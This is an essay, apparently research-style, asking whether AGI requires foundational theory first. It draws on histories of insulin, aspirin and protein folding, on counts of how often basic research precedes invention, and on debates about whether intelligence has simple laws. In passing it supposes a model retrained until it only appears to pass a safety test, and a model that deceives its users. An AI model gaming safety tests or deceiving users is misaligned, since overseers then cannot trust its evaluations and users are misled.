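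James Watson and Francis Crick worked out DNA's structure in 1953, using X-ray images by Rosalind Franklin and others. Of the four bases, A always pairs with T, and C with G. Either strand therefore determines the other, so a cell can copy DNA by separating the strands and building each a new partner. The structure also let biologists state precisely the problem of how a sequence of bases specifies a sequence of amino acids. Two bases in a row give only 4² = 16 combinations, too few for twenty amino acids, while triplets give 4³ = 64. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei put RNA, the working copy that cells make of DNA, into a cell extract. The RNA repeated a single base, and the extract produced a chain of a single amino acid. By 1966 biologists knew what all 64 triplets meant.

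The tools for cutting DNA came from research on viruses that infect bacteria. *Looking Back*, a history of enzymes, begins the story in 1952, when Salvador Luria and Giuseppe Bertani noticed that viruses grown in one strain of bacteria did badly in another. About ten years later Werner Arber proposed that bacteria cut up foreign DNA with enzymes, and in 1970 Hamilton Smith found an enzyme that cut at a specific sequence. By 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and two colleagues had spliced pieces of DNA into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, and put the plasmid into bacteria (El-Gewely, 2025, *Recombinant DNA the Bio-Revolution, Between Promise, Hurdles, and Achievements*).

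Frederick Sanger published the order of insulin's amino acids in 1955. Insulin has 51 amino acids in two chains, so a gene for it needs at least 153 bases, and researchers could use the genetic code to write one out. In 1978 a team that included the new company Genentech had one strain of bacteria make each chain, attached to a larger bacterial protein. The team then cut the chains free with a chemical and joined them, as *Strategies to Enhance Periplasmic Recombinant Protein Production Yields in Escherichia coli* explains. US regulators approved the drug in 1982.

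Trial and error could hardly have replaced this work. There are about 10⁹² sequences of 153 bases, and a random one does not produce even a small amount of insulin, so researchers would have had nothing to improve on. Success depended on the discoveries, though, not on who made them. In *A Speculative History of DNA*, Cobb (2016) imagines that Avery died in 1934 and sketches four other ways biologists might have found out what DNA does.

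These discoveries were necessary for making insulin in bacteria, but not for treating diabetes, which doctors had been doing since 1922 with insulin from animal pancreases. A theory might likewise be necessary for one way of building AGI but not for others.

Still, someone who thinks AGI needs foundational discoveries first could reasonably hope for a history like this one. Neither Mendel nor Luria was trying to manufacture a drug. At each stage, researchers worked on a question they had some way to attack, as Hamming advised, and making insulin in bacteria became such a question only near the end. It is hard to tell in advance whether AGI is as far off as bacterial insulin was in 1860 or as close as it was in 1975.

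### Aspirin

Aspirin was made in pure, stable form 74 years before anyone knew how it worked, according to the dates in *Aspirin*, a review of the drug's history. In 1763 Edward Stone, an English clergyman, reported that willow bark had helped 50 patients with fevers. He had tried it because he believed that remedies often grow near the causes of disease, and both willows and fevers are common in damp places. Chemists isolated the bark's active ingredient in the 1820s. In 1897 Felix Hoffmann, at the German company Bayer, made a pure, stable form of a related compound, acetylsalicylic acid, which Bayer soon sold as aspirin. In 1971 John Vane showed that aspirin reduces the body's production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation.

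Drug companies did not need to know how aspirin worked to find similar drugs. They could look for other compounds that had the same effects, and they introduced phenylbutazone in the 1940s, the fenamates in the 1950s and indomethacin in the 1960s, according to *From NSAIDs to Glucocorticoids and Beyond*. Knowing the mechanism later helped them make drugs that were more selective. Aspirin blocks two related enzymes, one of which helps protect the stomach, so companies designed drugs that mostly spared that enzyme. Merck withdrew one of these drugs, Vioxx, in 2004 after a clinical trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

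Medicine can therefore make treatments fairly safe without much theory by testing them on many people and continuing to monitor the results. This approach revealed a danger in Vioxx that its designers had not prevented despite knowing its mechanism, but only after millions of people had taken the drug. The method assumes that future cases will resemble those already tested. That assumption is safer for aspirin, which stays the same from year to year, than for AI systems, which developers keep replacing with more capable ones.

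### Predicting how proteins fold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In the late 1950s and 1960s, Christian Anfinsen's experiments showed that many proteins fold by themselves in a test tube, so the order of the amino acids must contain the information for the final shape. *Emergence* (2025) distinguishes between predicting the final shape from the sequence and explaining how the chain gets there so quickly. Cyrus Levinthal estimated in 1969 that a typical protein could take 10³⁰⁰ shapes. The chain could not try them all in the lifetime of the universe, yet some proteins fold in milliseconds.

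Since 1994, research groups have tested their predictions of proteins' final shapes every two years in a contest called CASP. The organisers choose proteins whose structures experimenters have just determined but not published, so that contestants cannot look up the answers. The main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a prediction puts close enough to the right place. The organisers informally regard a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google's DeepMind, had a median score of 92.4 overall and 87.0 on the hardest class of proteins, according to DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020).

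*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that AlphaFold 2 does not derive a protein's shape from a compact theory of folding. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 known structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, and on large databases of protein sequences. The sequences help because, as species evolve, a mutation in one of two amino acids that touch in the folded protein often survives only if the other changes to fit. Positions that tend to change together across many species are therefore probably neighbours. AlphaFold 2 is much less accurate with fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare.

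The usual theory-first approach was to calculate the forces between a protein's atoms and simulate the folding. Physicists know the underlying laws well, but the simulation was difficult even for proteins of moderate size, because it takes an enormous amount of computation and small errors in the forces matter. A correct theory can be of little practical use if applying it takes too much computation.

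A recent test of general-purpose AI models shows how much the data still matter. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked twelve coding agents to predict structures from the 2024 contest without specialised neural networks. The best agent averaged 56.9 when it could search databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 when it could not. Standard physics-based energy calculations were barely better than chance at picking the better of two attempts by the same agent.

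DeepMind's success was mainly with single proteins. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that contestants in the 2024 CASP contest did not miss the overall fold of any single-protein target. Groups of proteins that fit together were harder, and each team got only about a quarter right among the most difficult third or so, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*. John Moult, who co-founded the contest, told Randolph (*Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, 2026) that there is "a whole string of these problems" still to solve, including how proteins switch between shapes as they work.

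*How Do Proteins Fold?* (Bustamante, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) describes two rival accounts of how a protein chain folds. In the funnel model, the protein drifts towards lower energy by any of a huge number of routes. In the foldon model, units of roughly 20 to 30 amino acids fold in a fixed order. In experiments on the protein cytochrome c, the same intermediate stages appeared in the same order every time. This favours the foldon model, but researchers have studied only a few proteins in this way. *Emergence* reports the more optimistic view that statistical physics has largely explained folding at a qualitative level. Even if that is right, a qualitative account does not identify which route a given protein takes.

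AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape, but Griffié, Shashkova and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Dynamics Beyond Structure Prediction*, point out that a correct final shape does not reveal how fast a protein folds or whether it will misfold, as proteins do in Alzheimer's disease. There is also no archive of folding pathways comparable to the Protein Data Bank. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting protein structures at any folding stage from sequence*, instead trained a network on about a million shapes from physical simulations. On one measure of how folded a protein is, its outputs covered 72% of the range, against 5% for repeated runs of AlphaFold 3. So machine learning may make progress on the folding process too, using simulated data where experimental data are lacking.

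*The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, a 2021 commentary, dismisses as semantics the objection that really solving protein folding would require understanding it. That seems right about predicting the final shape. AlphaFold 2 is a strong counterexample to the idea that people must understand a process before they can predict its result, but a weaker one to the idea that they need science first, because DeepMind had Anfinsen's evidence that the sequence determines the shape, decades of laboratory measurements, and an agreed way to score predictions. A company that wants to predict what an AI system will do in situations that have never occurred has no archive of right answers to train on.

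Bustamante and colleagues also make a comparison with RNA that bears on whether a simple theory exists at all. The energy of a folded RNA molecule is roughly a sum of three parts:

E = E_local + E_overall + E_coupling

In RNA, the local part comes from bases pairing up into helices and loops, the overall part from how these fit together in space, and the coupling from the effect of each on the other. The local part is the largest and the coupling is by far the smallest, so a researcher can work out the helices first, from simple pairing rules, and then arrange them. In proteins the coupling is too large to ignore, because whether a stretch of the chain forms a stable helix depends on the rest of the protein. The RNA method therefore fails for proteins, and almost seventy years of work have not produced a "folding code" for them.

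Both molecules are chains that cells build from a small set of parts, and nobody could have told from that description which one would have simple rules. Intelligence could be like either. Theorists could explain abilities such as memory, planning and language one at a time if they are nearly independent, but if each depends heavily on the others, a theory of one ability might not explain much about intelligence as a whole.

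### Natural selection as a kind of theory

Some researchers ask whether intelligence is more like momentum, which has an exact formula, or like an organism's fitness, which doesn't. Even if it is like fitness, there could still be a theory of intelligence, because biology has a theory of fitness.

Charles Darwin's argument in *On the Origin of Species* (1859) needs only three facts: organisms vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Those variants therefore become more common. Darwin did not know how heredity worked, and blending inheritance was a serious problem for his theory because it would dilute any useful variation. Mendel's theory of discrete hereditary units removed the problem, and by the 1930s biologists had combined the two theories into a mathematical one.

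In the simplest case, a large population contains two types, A and B, that reproduce by copying themselves. If p is the fraction that are type A, and w_A and w_B are the average numbers of offspring, or fitnesses, then after one generation

p_new / (1 − p_new) = (w_A / w_B) × p / (1 − p)

If A starts as one in a thousand and has 1% more offspring than B, the ratio of A to B grows by 1% a generation, and A makes up half the population after about 700 generations. The formula gives the consequences of a difference in fitness, but not the fitness of any organism. Biologists have to measure that, because it depends on the organism's whole body and on where it lives. For example, one copy of the sickle-cell gene protects people against malaria, while two copies cause a severe disease, so the gene can be an advantage where malaria is common and a burden where it is rare.

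Evolutionary theory still unifies biology. It explains why a harmful gene stays common where there is malaria, why whales have hip bones, and why species fall into families. It also rules things out. For example, Darwin wrote that a structure formed for the exclusive good of another species would destroy his theory.

A foundation like this for intelligence would state the conditions under which systems become more capable, and what kinds of ability to expect from a given kind of training or environment. It would not provide a formula for how intelligent a given system is. People would study the details of each system case by case, as researchers who look inside trained networks already do, sometimes calling their work a biology of networks. Such a foundation could start from the fact that training keeps whatever lowers the loss, whether or not the developers wanted it.

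Such a theory might not help much with building AGI. Farmers bred better cattle for thousands of years before Darwin, who learned much from pigeon breeders. The theory would be more useful for making limited predictions. Biologists can predict that heavy use of an antibiotic will favour bacteria that resist it, though they can't predict what species will exist in a million years. The equivalent warning for AI would be that developers who keep retraining a model until it passes a safety test may end up with a model that is good at passing the test. That warning would be useful, but it would not show whether a particular model is safe.

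Darwin also had thousands of species to compare, on islands and continents where they had evolved separately. Theorists of intelligence have fewer independent cases, because animal brains share ancestry and most leading AI systems learn in similar ways from text that people wrote.

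## Counts of how often research precedes invention

Since the 1960s, several groups have tried counting instead of choosing case histories. They take a set of inventions, list the research behind each, and work out what share of it was basic. Their answers range from almost none to about 70%.

### Bush's claim

Most of these studies test a claim by Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the US government's wartime research office. Bush (1945) told the president in *Science The Endless Frontier* that new products and processes rest on new principles, which basic research has to supply. He warned that a country relying on others for its basic knowledge would progress slowly in industry and be weak in trade (quoted in Tufts Now, 2025).

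The political scientist Donald Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, finds two ideas in Bush's report. One is that basic research looks for general laws without concern for use, and that applied work will drive it out if the two are mixed. The other is that basic research is the "pacemaker" of technology. Bush supported the second idea with examples such as penicillin and radar, but he didn't count how often research preceded invention.

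### Project Hindsight

The US military spent about $10 billion on research between 1945 and 1963, and the Department of Defense wanted to know what it had got for the money. For *Project Hindsight* (1969), a report from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, teams of specialists examined 20 weapons and other military systems, including missiles, torpedoes, a radar and a transport aircraft. They compared most of them with an older system that did roughly the same job, and traced the improvements back to "events", each a new idea together with the work that first tested it. A new howitzer took five to seven events, while the step from the Minuteman I missile to the Minuteman II took about 50.

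The teams documented 710 events and classed 91% as technology and 9% as science. In an earlier summary, project leaders Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson attributed 0.3% of the events, or about two, to science with no practical goal. Fewer than 16% of the technological events drew on any science done after 1935. The rest applied older theory, came from trial and measurement, or needed no scientific explanation.

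Much of the knowledge also came after development had begun. This was true of 41% of the events for the Lance missile and 60% for the Minuteman II. The Lance's developers had started work after being assured that the necessary science and technology already existed. When recent science did help, it was usually through what the report calls a "mop-up" effort, in which engineers had a technology that worked fairly well and scientists then found out why. Noisy torpedo propellers, for example, led to studies of cavitation, the formation of bubbles in fast-moving water, and those studies led to quieter propellers.

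Scientists objected as soon as the first results came out. According to Physics Today's *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study*, even the federal officials who wanted to borrow the method doubted that the findings had much to do with the usefulness of basic research in general. The counting seems to have been fairly reliable. When two teams studied the same torpedo separately, one found almost 40% more events than the other, but both teams' events were distributed similarly across funders, laboratories and costs. The problem was that the rules had teams trace technology back only to about 1945, or to the design of the older system, and science only to about 1935.

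### TRACES

The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, commissioned its own study from the IIT Research Institute in Chicago. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covers five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, magnetic ferrites (ceramic materials used in early computer memories) and matrix isolation, a technique for trapping reactive molecules in a frozen gas.

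The researchers sorted the events behind each innovation into research with no practical aim, research with a practical aim, and development. Some events dated from the 1850s. About 70% of the events were research with no practical aim, and these were most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation. Roughly 90% of this research was complete ten years before it appeared.

Each study reached a conclusion its sponsor could use. Hindsight credited military funding, directly or indirectly, with about 95% of the knowledge used in the weapons, and TRACES credited the kind of research the National Science Foundation supports. That is reason for suspicion, but both teams could have counted honestly and still disagreed. A simplified history of magnetic-core memory, which stored each bit in a tiny ferrite ring, shows how.

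| Event | Kind of work | Recent enough for Hindsight? |
|---|---|---|
| Weiss's theory of magnetism (1907) | Basic | No |
| Crystal structure of magnetite, a natural ferrite (1915) | Basic | No |
| Heisenberg's quantum explanation of magnetism (1928) | Basic | No |
| First manufactured ferrite magnets (1930) | Technology | No |
| Néel's theory of why ferrites are magnetic (1948) | Basic | Yes |
| Forrester's design for a core memory (1949) | Technology | Yes |
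| Ferrites that switch sharply between two states (about 1951) | Technology | Yes |
| Working memory in MIT's Whirlwind computer (1953) | Technology | Yes |

The share of events classed as basic research can change even when the invention stays the same. The TRACES researchers would have counted all eight events, four of them basic, or 50%. Under Hindsight's dates only the last four remain, and one of them is basic, or 25%. If the team splits the 1953 entry into five events, for shaping the rings, wiring them, driving them, testing them and assembling the whole, the share falls to one in eight. If the team decides that the engineers could have managed without Néel's theory, the share falls to zero.

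Both methods also give each event the same weight. Hindsight defended this by pointing out that a transistor would be of little use in a missile's computer if the other parts were still huge and leaky. That is fair for the finished missile, but equal weighting counts a discovery that opened up a whole industry the same as a better way to weld aluminium.

The choice of inventions probably affected the counts too. Hindsight mostly compared new weapons with older ones of the same type, while TRACES more often studied new kinds of invention. Hindsight acknowledged that a study of the first atomic bomb would have given a different result, because the bomb depended on a small number of very important discoveries.

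### Heart and lung medicine

The next well-known count came from medicine. *Ben Franklin and Open Heart Surgery*, by Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, begins with a 1966 speech in which President Lyndon Johnson said it was time to "zero in on the targets" and apply the basic research already done. Comroe and Dripps doubted that lessons from weapons applied to medicine, and published their own count in *Science* in 1976.

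Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps asked doctors to choose the ten most important advances in treating heart and lung disease, such as open-heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure. With consultants, they listed 137 bodies of knowledge that the advances had needed. For open-heart surgery, these included blood typing, anticoagulants and the survival of organs at low temperature. They then picked out 529 key articles and judged that 62% reported basic research and 41% had no clinical aim at the time.

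Supporters of basic research often cited these figures, but the method was loose. Richard Smith, later the editor of the *British Medical Journal*, called the study unscientific in 1987. Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, tried to repeat it for the intensive care of newborn babies and gave up. They could not find a rule for deciding which knowledge was essential. For instance, giving steroids to women about to deliver early became common only after researchers pooled the results of several trials, so the statistical method for pooling results seemed essential too. They also found no way of choosing key papers that would give someone else the same list.

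So they followed citations instead. Starting with papers from 1995–99 on five advances in newborn care, they collected the papers these cited, kept the most cited 5%, and repeated the process until they had four generations. Only 2 to 21% of the research was basic, depending on the advance. They rightly warned against making too much of this. Comroe and Dripps had counted any search for a mechanism as basic, even in patients, and a trail of citations that begins in clinical journals is likely to stay near them. The low figure doesn't refute the high one, but it shows how much the result depends on the method. The literature is also very small. Mason, Green and Grant (2001), in *Factors that lead to advances in neonatal intensive care*, described the 1976 study as still the only one to compare the clinical benefits of basic and applied research.

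### Asking firms and following patents

For *Academic Research and Industrial Innovation* (1991), the economist Edwin Mansfield asked research executives at 76 large American firms in seven industries about the new products and processes they had introduced between 1975 and 1985. The executives reported that about 11% of the products and 9% of the processes would have been substantially delayed, or never developed, without academic research from the previous 15 years. For products, the share was 27% at drug companies and 1% at oil companies. Recent academic research had given substantial help with another 8% of all the products and 6% of the processes. A follow-up covering 1986 to 1994 put the first pair of averages somewhat higher, at 15% and 11%.

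Mansfield's question is better than a count of events because it is about what would have happened without the research. But the answers rely on the memories of executives, who may not know where their engineers' ideas came from, and the question leaves out all older science. It also treats a delay of a year or so as dependence, so an executive could answer yes even if the product would have been possible without the research.

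In *The Dual Frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones traced citations among 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research articles. A patent that cites an article is one step from science. A patent that cites no articles, but does cite that first patent, is two steps away, and so on. Such chains connected 61% of the patents to an earlier article, and 80% of the articles that had been cited at least once to a later patent. The typical distance was two to four steps.

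The citation chains behind these figures form easily. If every document cites ten others, three steps can reach a thousand documents. Inventors, lawyers and patent examiners also add citations to work they didn't learn from. A chain is therefore weak evidence that the inventor needed the article, although the 39% of patents with no chain are some evidence against Bush's picture.

Newer studies try to isolate cause and effect. Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and Sampat (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*, used quirks in how the US National Institutes of Health awards grants, which give some research areas more money than others of similar promise. An extra $10 million led to about 2.7 more patents by companies, and about half of those patents were for a different disease from the one the grant targeted. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Public Science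 on Corporate R&D*, used political changes in federal research budgets and found that established firms responded to university science when it reached them as inventions or as people with doctorates, but hardly at all to published knowledge by itself. If that holds for AI, a theory of intelligence might matter mostly through the people who learn it.

### Stokes's grid

All these counts need a line between basic and applied work, and Stokes thought Bush had drawn it badly. Bush put research on a single scale, so that moving towards use meant moving away from understanding. Stokes treated them as two separate questions, which gives four boxes:

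| | Not aimed at use | Aimed at use |
|---|---|---|
| **Aimed at understanding** | Niels Bohr's work on the atom | Louis Pasteur's work on microbes |
| **Not aimed at understanding** | Careful observation of particular things, such as birdwatching | Thomas Edison's work on electric lighting |

Pasteur's work is hard to fit into Bush's division between basic and applied research, because he wanted to know what microbes do and also to stop wine from spoiling and people from dying of rabies. A coder who must label the work either basic or applied has to ignore one of these aims. Comroe and Dripps's figures suggest that research with both kinds of aim is common. If 62% of their key articles were basic and only 41% had no clinical aim, then at least 21% were basic research with a clinical aim.

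The aims of research are also hard to determine afterwards. A company may pay for a project because it wants a product, while the scientist doing the work mainly wants to understand a crystal. Carnot's theory of heat engines belongs in Pasteur's box, as do most of the theories proposed as foundations for AGI. Such theories might count as research with a mission under the TRACES categories, but Comroe and Dripps would probably have called them basic.

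### A base rate for AGI

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases, and here it is hard to decide which cases are similar. If AGI will be an improved version of today's systems, Hindsight is the better guide, and developers should expect to find much of what they need while building. If AGI requires an ability that current systems lack entirely, TRACES is the better guide. Even TRACES does not clearly favour waiting for new science. If AGI followed its pattern and appeared in 2036, it would rest mostly on basic research already done by 2026, perhaps without anyone noticing its importance.

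Like the famous case histories, most of these counts start from successes, so even a perfect count couldn't show how much a theory helps. Suppose that 100 projects have a new scientific theory to work from and 20 of them succeed, while 100 others have none and 5 succeed. Then 20 of the 25 successes, or 80%, came after a theory. If 900 projects had no theory and succeeded at the same 5% rate, there would be 45 successes without a theory, and the share would fall to 20 out of 65, or 31%. Yet in both cases a theory quadruples the chance of success. Measuring that effect requires counting failures too, which Hindsight judged too hard to define.

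A place on the list also doesn't prove that a discovery was indispensable. Someone else might have made it a year later, or engineers might have found a way round it. It is just as easy to leave out discoveries that were indispensable. Hindsight noted that counting each use of Newton's laws or Maxwell's equations would have brought the total far above its 710 events. Engineers had learned these laws at university and no longer thought of them as research. A count for AGI could miss calculus, probability theory and the theory of computation in the same way.

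My reading of the numbers would be wrong if it turned them into a single probability that AGI needs a theory first.

The studies suggest that new basic science is sometimes decisive in an invention but often plays no part, and that it matters more for new kinds of device than for improvements to old ones. They measured only whether something was built, not whether its makers could predict how it would behave or keep it from doing harm.

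## Expert argument and surveys on whether intelligence has simple laws

Building the theory first works only if there is a theory compact enough for people to find. Intelligence might follow from a few principles, or it might be a large collection of tricks that happen to work well together. Researchers have argued about this since at least the 1970s, mostly by analogy with other sciences.

### The intelligibility of intelligence

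John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought that human-level AI might take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the breakthroughs coming before the project. The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby compared the mind to a Swiss army knife, with a separate tool for each problem our ancestors faced. *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010) puts these views at opposite ends of a scale of intelligibility, which it defines as the extent to which efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple general principles, rather than being a collection of solutions to special cases.

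The word "efficient" matters because a simple solution exists in principle. With infinite computing power and endless data, a program that fits in 100 lines of Python could learn to predict any source of data at least as well as any other computable method. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's definition of an ideal agent, builds on the same idea. But there may be no simple solution that a real computer could run.

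If intelligence is highly intelligible, Salamon and colleagues expect human-level AI to come from a conceptual breakthrough, with little warning. Neuroscientists who understood why the brain works could build something similar before anyone could copy a whole brain in software. AI systems that surpassed people would also be much better at designing AI, so progress beyond the human level could be sudden. But people might understand the designs well enough to show in advance that they were safe. If intelligence is not very intelligible, they expect progress to be gradual and to rely on black boxes. People would then have more time to make AI safe, but the systems should be too complicated for proofs of safety.

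Most of the evidence in the paper comes from animals. Brain size correlates with intelligence among people, among rats and across species. If a brain were a mass of special tricks, adding more of the same tissue should not help much, just as no simple edit to the first half of a phone book produces the numbers in the second half. Complex learning also evolved separately in cephalopods (such as octopuses), crows, parrots, elephants and primates, so it may be fairly easy to evolve once an animal has a nervous system. On the other hand, people are very good at seeing and finding their way but poor at long sums in their heads, as one would expect if they were doing sums with specialised abilities that evolved for other jobs.

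AI's record up to 2010 was also mixed. Some progress came from general methods, such as networks for reasoning about probabilities, and some from special tricks, such as Google's PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links between them. Salamon and colleagues concluded that the evidence weakly favoured intelligibility, but called this conclusion extremely preliminary.

They also discuss the "no free lunch" theorems, which set a mathematical limit on learning. Suppose a learner has seen the digits 1, 0, 1, 0 and has to guess the next one. If every possible sequence of digits were equally common, 1 and 0 would be equally likely to come next, and no rule could beat a coin toss. A learner does well only where its assumptions fit the world. General intelligence is therefore possible only if many different tasks share some regularities, and a theory of intelligence would have to include a description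 of those regularities.

The animal evidence suggests that enlarging a working brain makes it more capable, but this helps the theory-first case less than it might seem to, because evolution enlarged brains without a theory. Developers have since done something similar with neural networks, in line with Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods using a lot of compute tend to beat hand-built knowledge. The training procedure is simple enough to write on one line, but it produces a network of billions of parameters that nobody fully understands. The 2010 scale has no obvious place for a simple procedure that produces a complicated system. Developers may need only a simple procedure to build an AGI, but to prove it safe they would also need the resulting system to be understandable.

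### Problems that may have no clean theory

David Marr, who studied vision at MIT, considered individual problems rather than intelligence as a whole. Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, separated the theory of a computation, which specifies what a system computes and why, from the algorithm, which specifies how. For example, one theory of the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, covers several algorithms that run on different kinds of hardware. Marr said that such a problem has a Type 1 theory, which needs to be found only once.

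Other problems may have only what Marr called a Type 2 theory. In these cases many processes solve the problem by acting at once, and their interaction is "its own simplest description". His main candidate was protein folding. Only a few of the forces on the protein chain are decisive at any moment, but which ones are decisive keeps changing, so a theory that leaves out most of the forces will go wrong at some stage.

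That guess has held up well, since AlphaFold 2 succeeded without a simple folding code. But Marr did not foresee its method. In 1977, the most promising approach seemed to be a detailed simulation of the whole process.

Marr suspected that English grammar might be similar. A speaker has to turn a thought, which is not a string, into a string of words from which a listener can recover roughly the same thought. Rules of grammar may be little more than useful conventions for doing this. If so, Noam Chomsky's abstract theory of syntax would only approximate what happens in the brain. Language models now write grammatical English although nobody gave them the rules. This fits Marr's suspicion but does not confirm it, because a network can also learn a task that has a clean theory, such as addition.

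A researcher who writes a large, clumsy program may hide the few decisions that would have led to a clean theory. But insisting on a clean theory can lead a researcher to hold on to one that is false. Béla Julesz proposed that people can tell two textures apart at a glance only if the textures differ in certain simple statistics, such as how the brightness of one point relates to that of another. The theory was neat and fitted much of the data, but Julesz then found textures that differ in this way and still look alike. Marr's own explanation was a rather untidy set of processes for grouping parts of an image.

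Marr said the principal difficulty in AI is that nobody can be sure whether a problem has a clean theory. Finding one would settle the question, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. The long search for a theory of intelligence is therefore only weak evidence that there isn't one. Marr also described a spectrum between clean and messy theories, and thought that even his cleanest theories of vision depended on messier ones. He advised starting with problems that probably do have clean theories, such as the early stages of vision, which is close to Hamming's advice to work on problems you have a way to attack. He thought a messy program with no theory behind it was interesting only if it worked. Today's language models meet that standard, which most AI programs of his time did not.

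### Momentum or fitness

In 2018 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, asked whether intelligence is more like momentum or evolutionary fitness. An object's momentum is its mass times its velocity, whatever it is made of. Fitness is as important to biology as momentum is to physics, but it has no such formula, and biologists have to measure it case by case.

Ngo used the phrase "realism about rationality" for the view that intelligence is more like momentum than fitness. This view makes it natural to look for an ideal theory of decisions, or for a simple framework that describes intelligence in general. Ngo doubted the view, and therefore also doubted the value of MIRI's foundational research. Intelligence looks messy in people, animals and neural networks. Ngo acknowledged that people can do many things that evolution never prepared them for, which suggests something more general underneath.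 But animals can also thrive in new environments, and that doesn't mean a formula can describe fitness.

Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, replied that intelligence probably is more like fitness and that this hardly matters. Biologists who noticed the similarities between animals were right to want a theory of evolution, and people who build intelligent machines should want its equivalent. Demski also pointed out that biologists have built further theories on the idea of fitness, such as the theory of kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives. Its central rule is that a gene for helping will spread if

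r b > c

where c is what the help costs the helper, b is what it gains the relative (both measured in offspring), and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is ½, so a gene that costs its carrier one offspring will spread if it gives siblings more than two extra. The rule is useful even though nobody can derive b or c from a description of the animal.

Another safety researcher, Rohin Shah, thought such a theory would still be too imprecise to build on. A programmer can write x + y in Python without thinking about how the chip adds, because the answer is practically always right. That reliability lets people stack one layer of software on another. If each layer were only roughly right, the errors would soon make the top layers useless. Shah thought a rough theory of rationality might explain things closely related to it, but would not help much with a real AI system many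 layers up.

Demski's answer drew on computer security, where engineers look for a safety argument that rests on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true. They do not need an exact model of every attacker. Demski also thought that developers might well build capable AI "blindly", using a great deal of compute, but could not be confident it was safe without understanding it better. So Demski was mainly defending theory as a way to make AI safe, and an AGI built by trial and error would not refute that.

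*Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the dispute, distinguishes two objections that anyone who wants to put theory first has to answer. Ngo doubted that there was a precise theory to find, and Shah doubted that having one would help people make real systems safe.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, thought Ngo was wrong about fitness, because its definition is clear enough for mathematicians to study how populations change. Kosoy compared a particular mind to the coastline of Africa. No simple equation describes the coastline, but we could use a fairly simple theory of planets to work out which continent shapes are possible and which are likely. In the same way, a simple theory could describe possible minds, even if each actual mind has many accidental features.

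One objection to Kosoy was that better algorithms are often more complicated. The schoolbook method for multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices (square tables of numbers) uses eight multiplications and four additions. Volker Strassen found a method that uses only seven multiplications but 18 additions and subtractions. It is faster for large matrices but much harder to understand. Kosoy replied that there could still be a theory of how performance depends on an algorithm's length and running time, even if the best algorithms became more and more complicated.

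That seems right, but it limits how useful the theory would be. A developer who wants to know whether a particular model will deceive its users needs a detailed description of that model, much like a map of a coastline. A general theory, like a theory of planets, would help only if it ruled out dangerous models altogether.

Ngo later reported a dramatic change of position, to something very close to the realism of the 2018 essay, and now thinks that researchers should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. This supports the comparison of intelligence to momentum less than it seems to, because the field Ngo now endorses includes Darwin's work on evolution as well as Turing's on computation, and evolution was Demski's example of a theory worth having. The field also includes Chomsky's work on syntax, a subject for which Marr suspected there was no clean theory.

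### Deutsch's argument from creativity

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, argues that nobody can build an AGI without a new theory. His essay *Creative Blocks* (2012) begins with the claim that a general-purpose computer, given enough time and memory, can imitate any physical object as closely as anyone likes. A brain is a physical object, so some possible program must be an AGI, but nobody knows how to write it.

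Deutsch thinks people are distinctive because they create new explanations. Like the philosopher Karl Popper, he thinks people do this by guessing and then criticising their guesses, not by extrapolating from data. Someone who had only extrapolated from twentieth-century calendars would have expected every year to begin with 19, but most people expected 2000 to follow 1999 because they could explain how years are numbered. In his view, programmers cannot write a program that creates explanations until someone understands how people create them, and reaching that understanding will take a breakthrough in philosophy.

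Deutsch's argument doesn't show that we must understand creativity before we can build it. Evolution produced creative people without understanding anything. Deutsch could reply that programmers, unlike evolution, have to know what they are writing. But AI developers now write a training procedure, and gradient descent finds a program that none of them could have specified.

AI models have also done things that are hard to describe as extrapolation, such as solving the Navier-Stokes problem. Presumably they had to try ideas and reject the ones that failed, which is close to Popper's account. Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because people had already stated the problem exactly and a proof can be checked step by step. Deutsch is more interested in cases like Darwin's, where someone must notice what needs explaining and invent the concepts to explain it.

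Some doubt remains about whether current methods can do that. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a possible "abstraction barrier" in which models that learn from human concepts cannot form new ones from raw data. Dilmegani's *AGI/Singularity* reports that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind said in early 2026 that AI was still limited in generating new questions and theories. By October, Hassabis nevertheless expected AGI within two or three years.

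A more direct test would be to train a model only on text written before 1900, give it the experimental results of the next few years, and see whether it came up with special relativity. If it did, that would refute nearly all of Deutsch's argument. A failure would be harder to interpret, since nearly all the physicists of the time also failed to discover it.

### What the surveys asked

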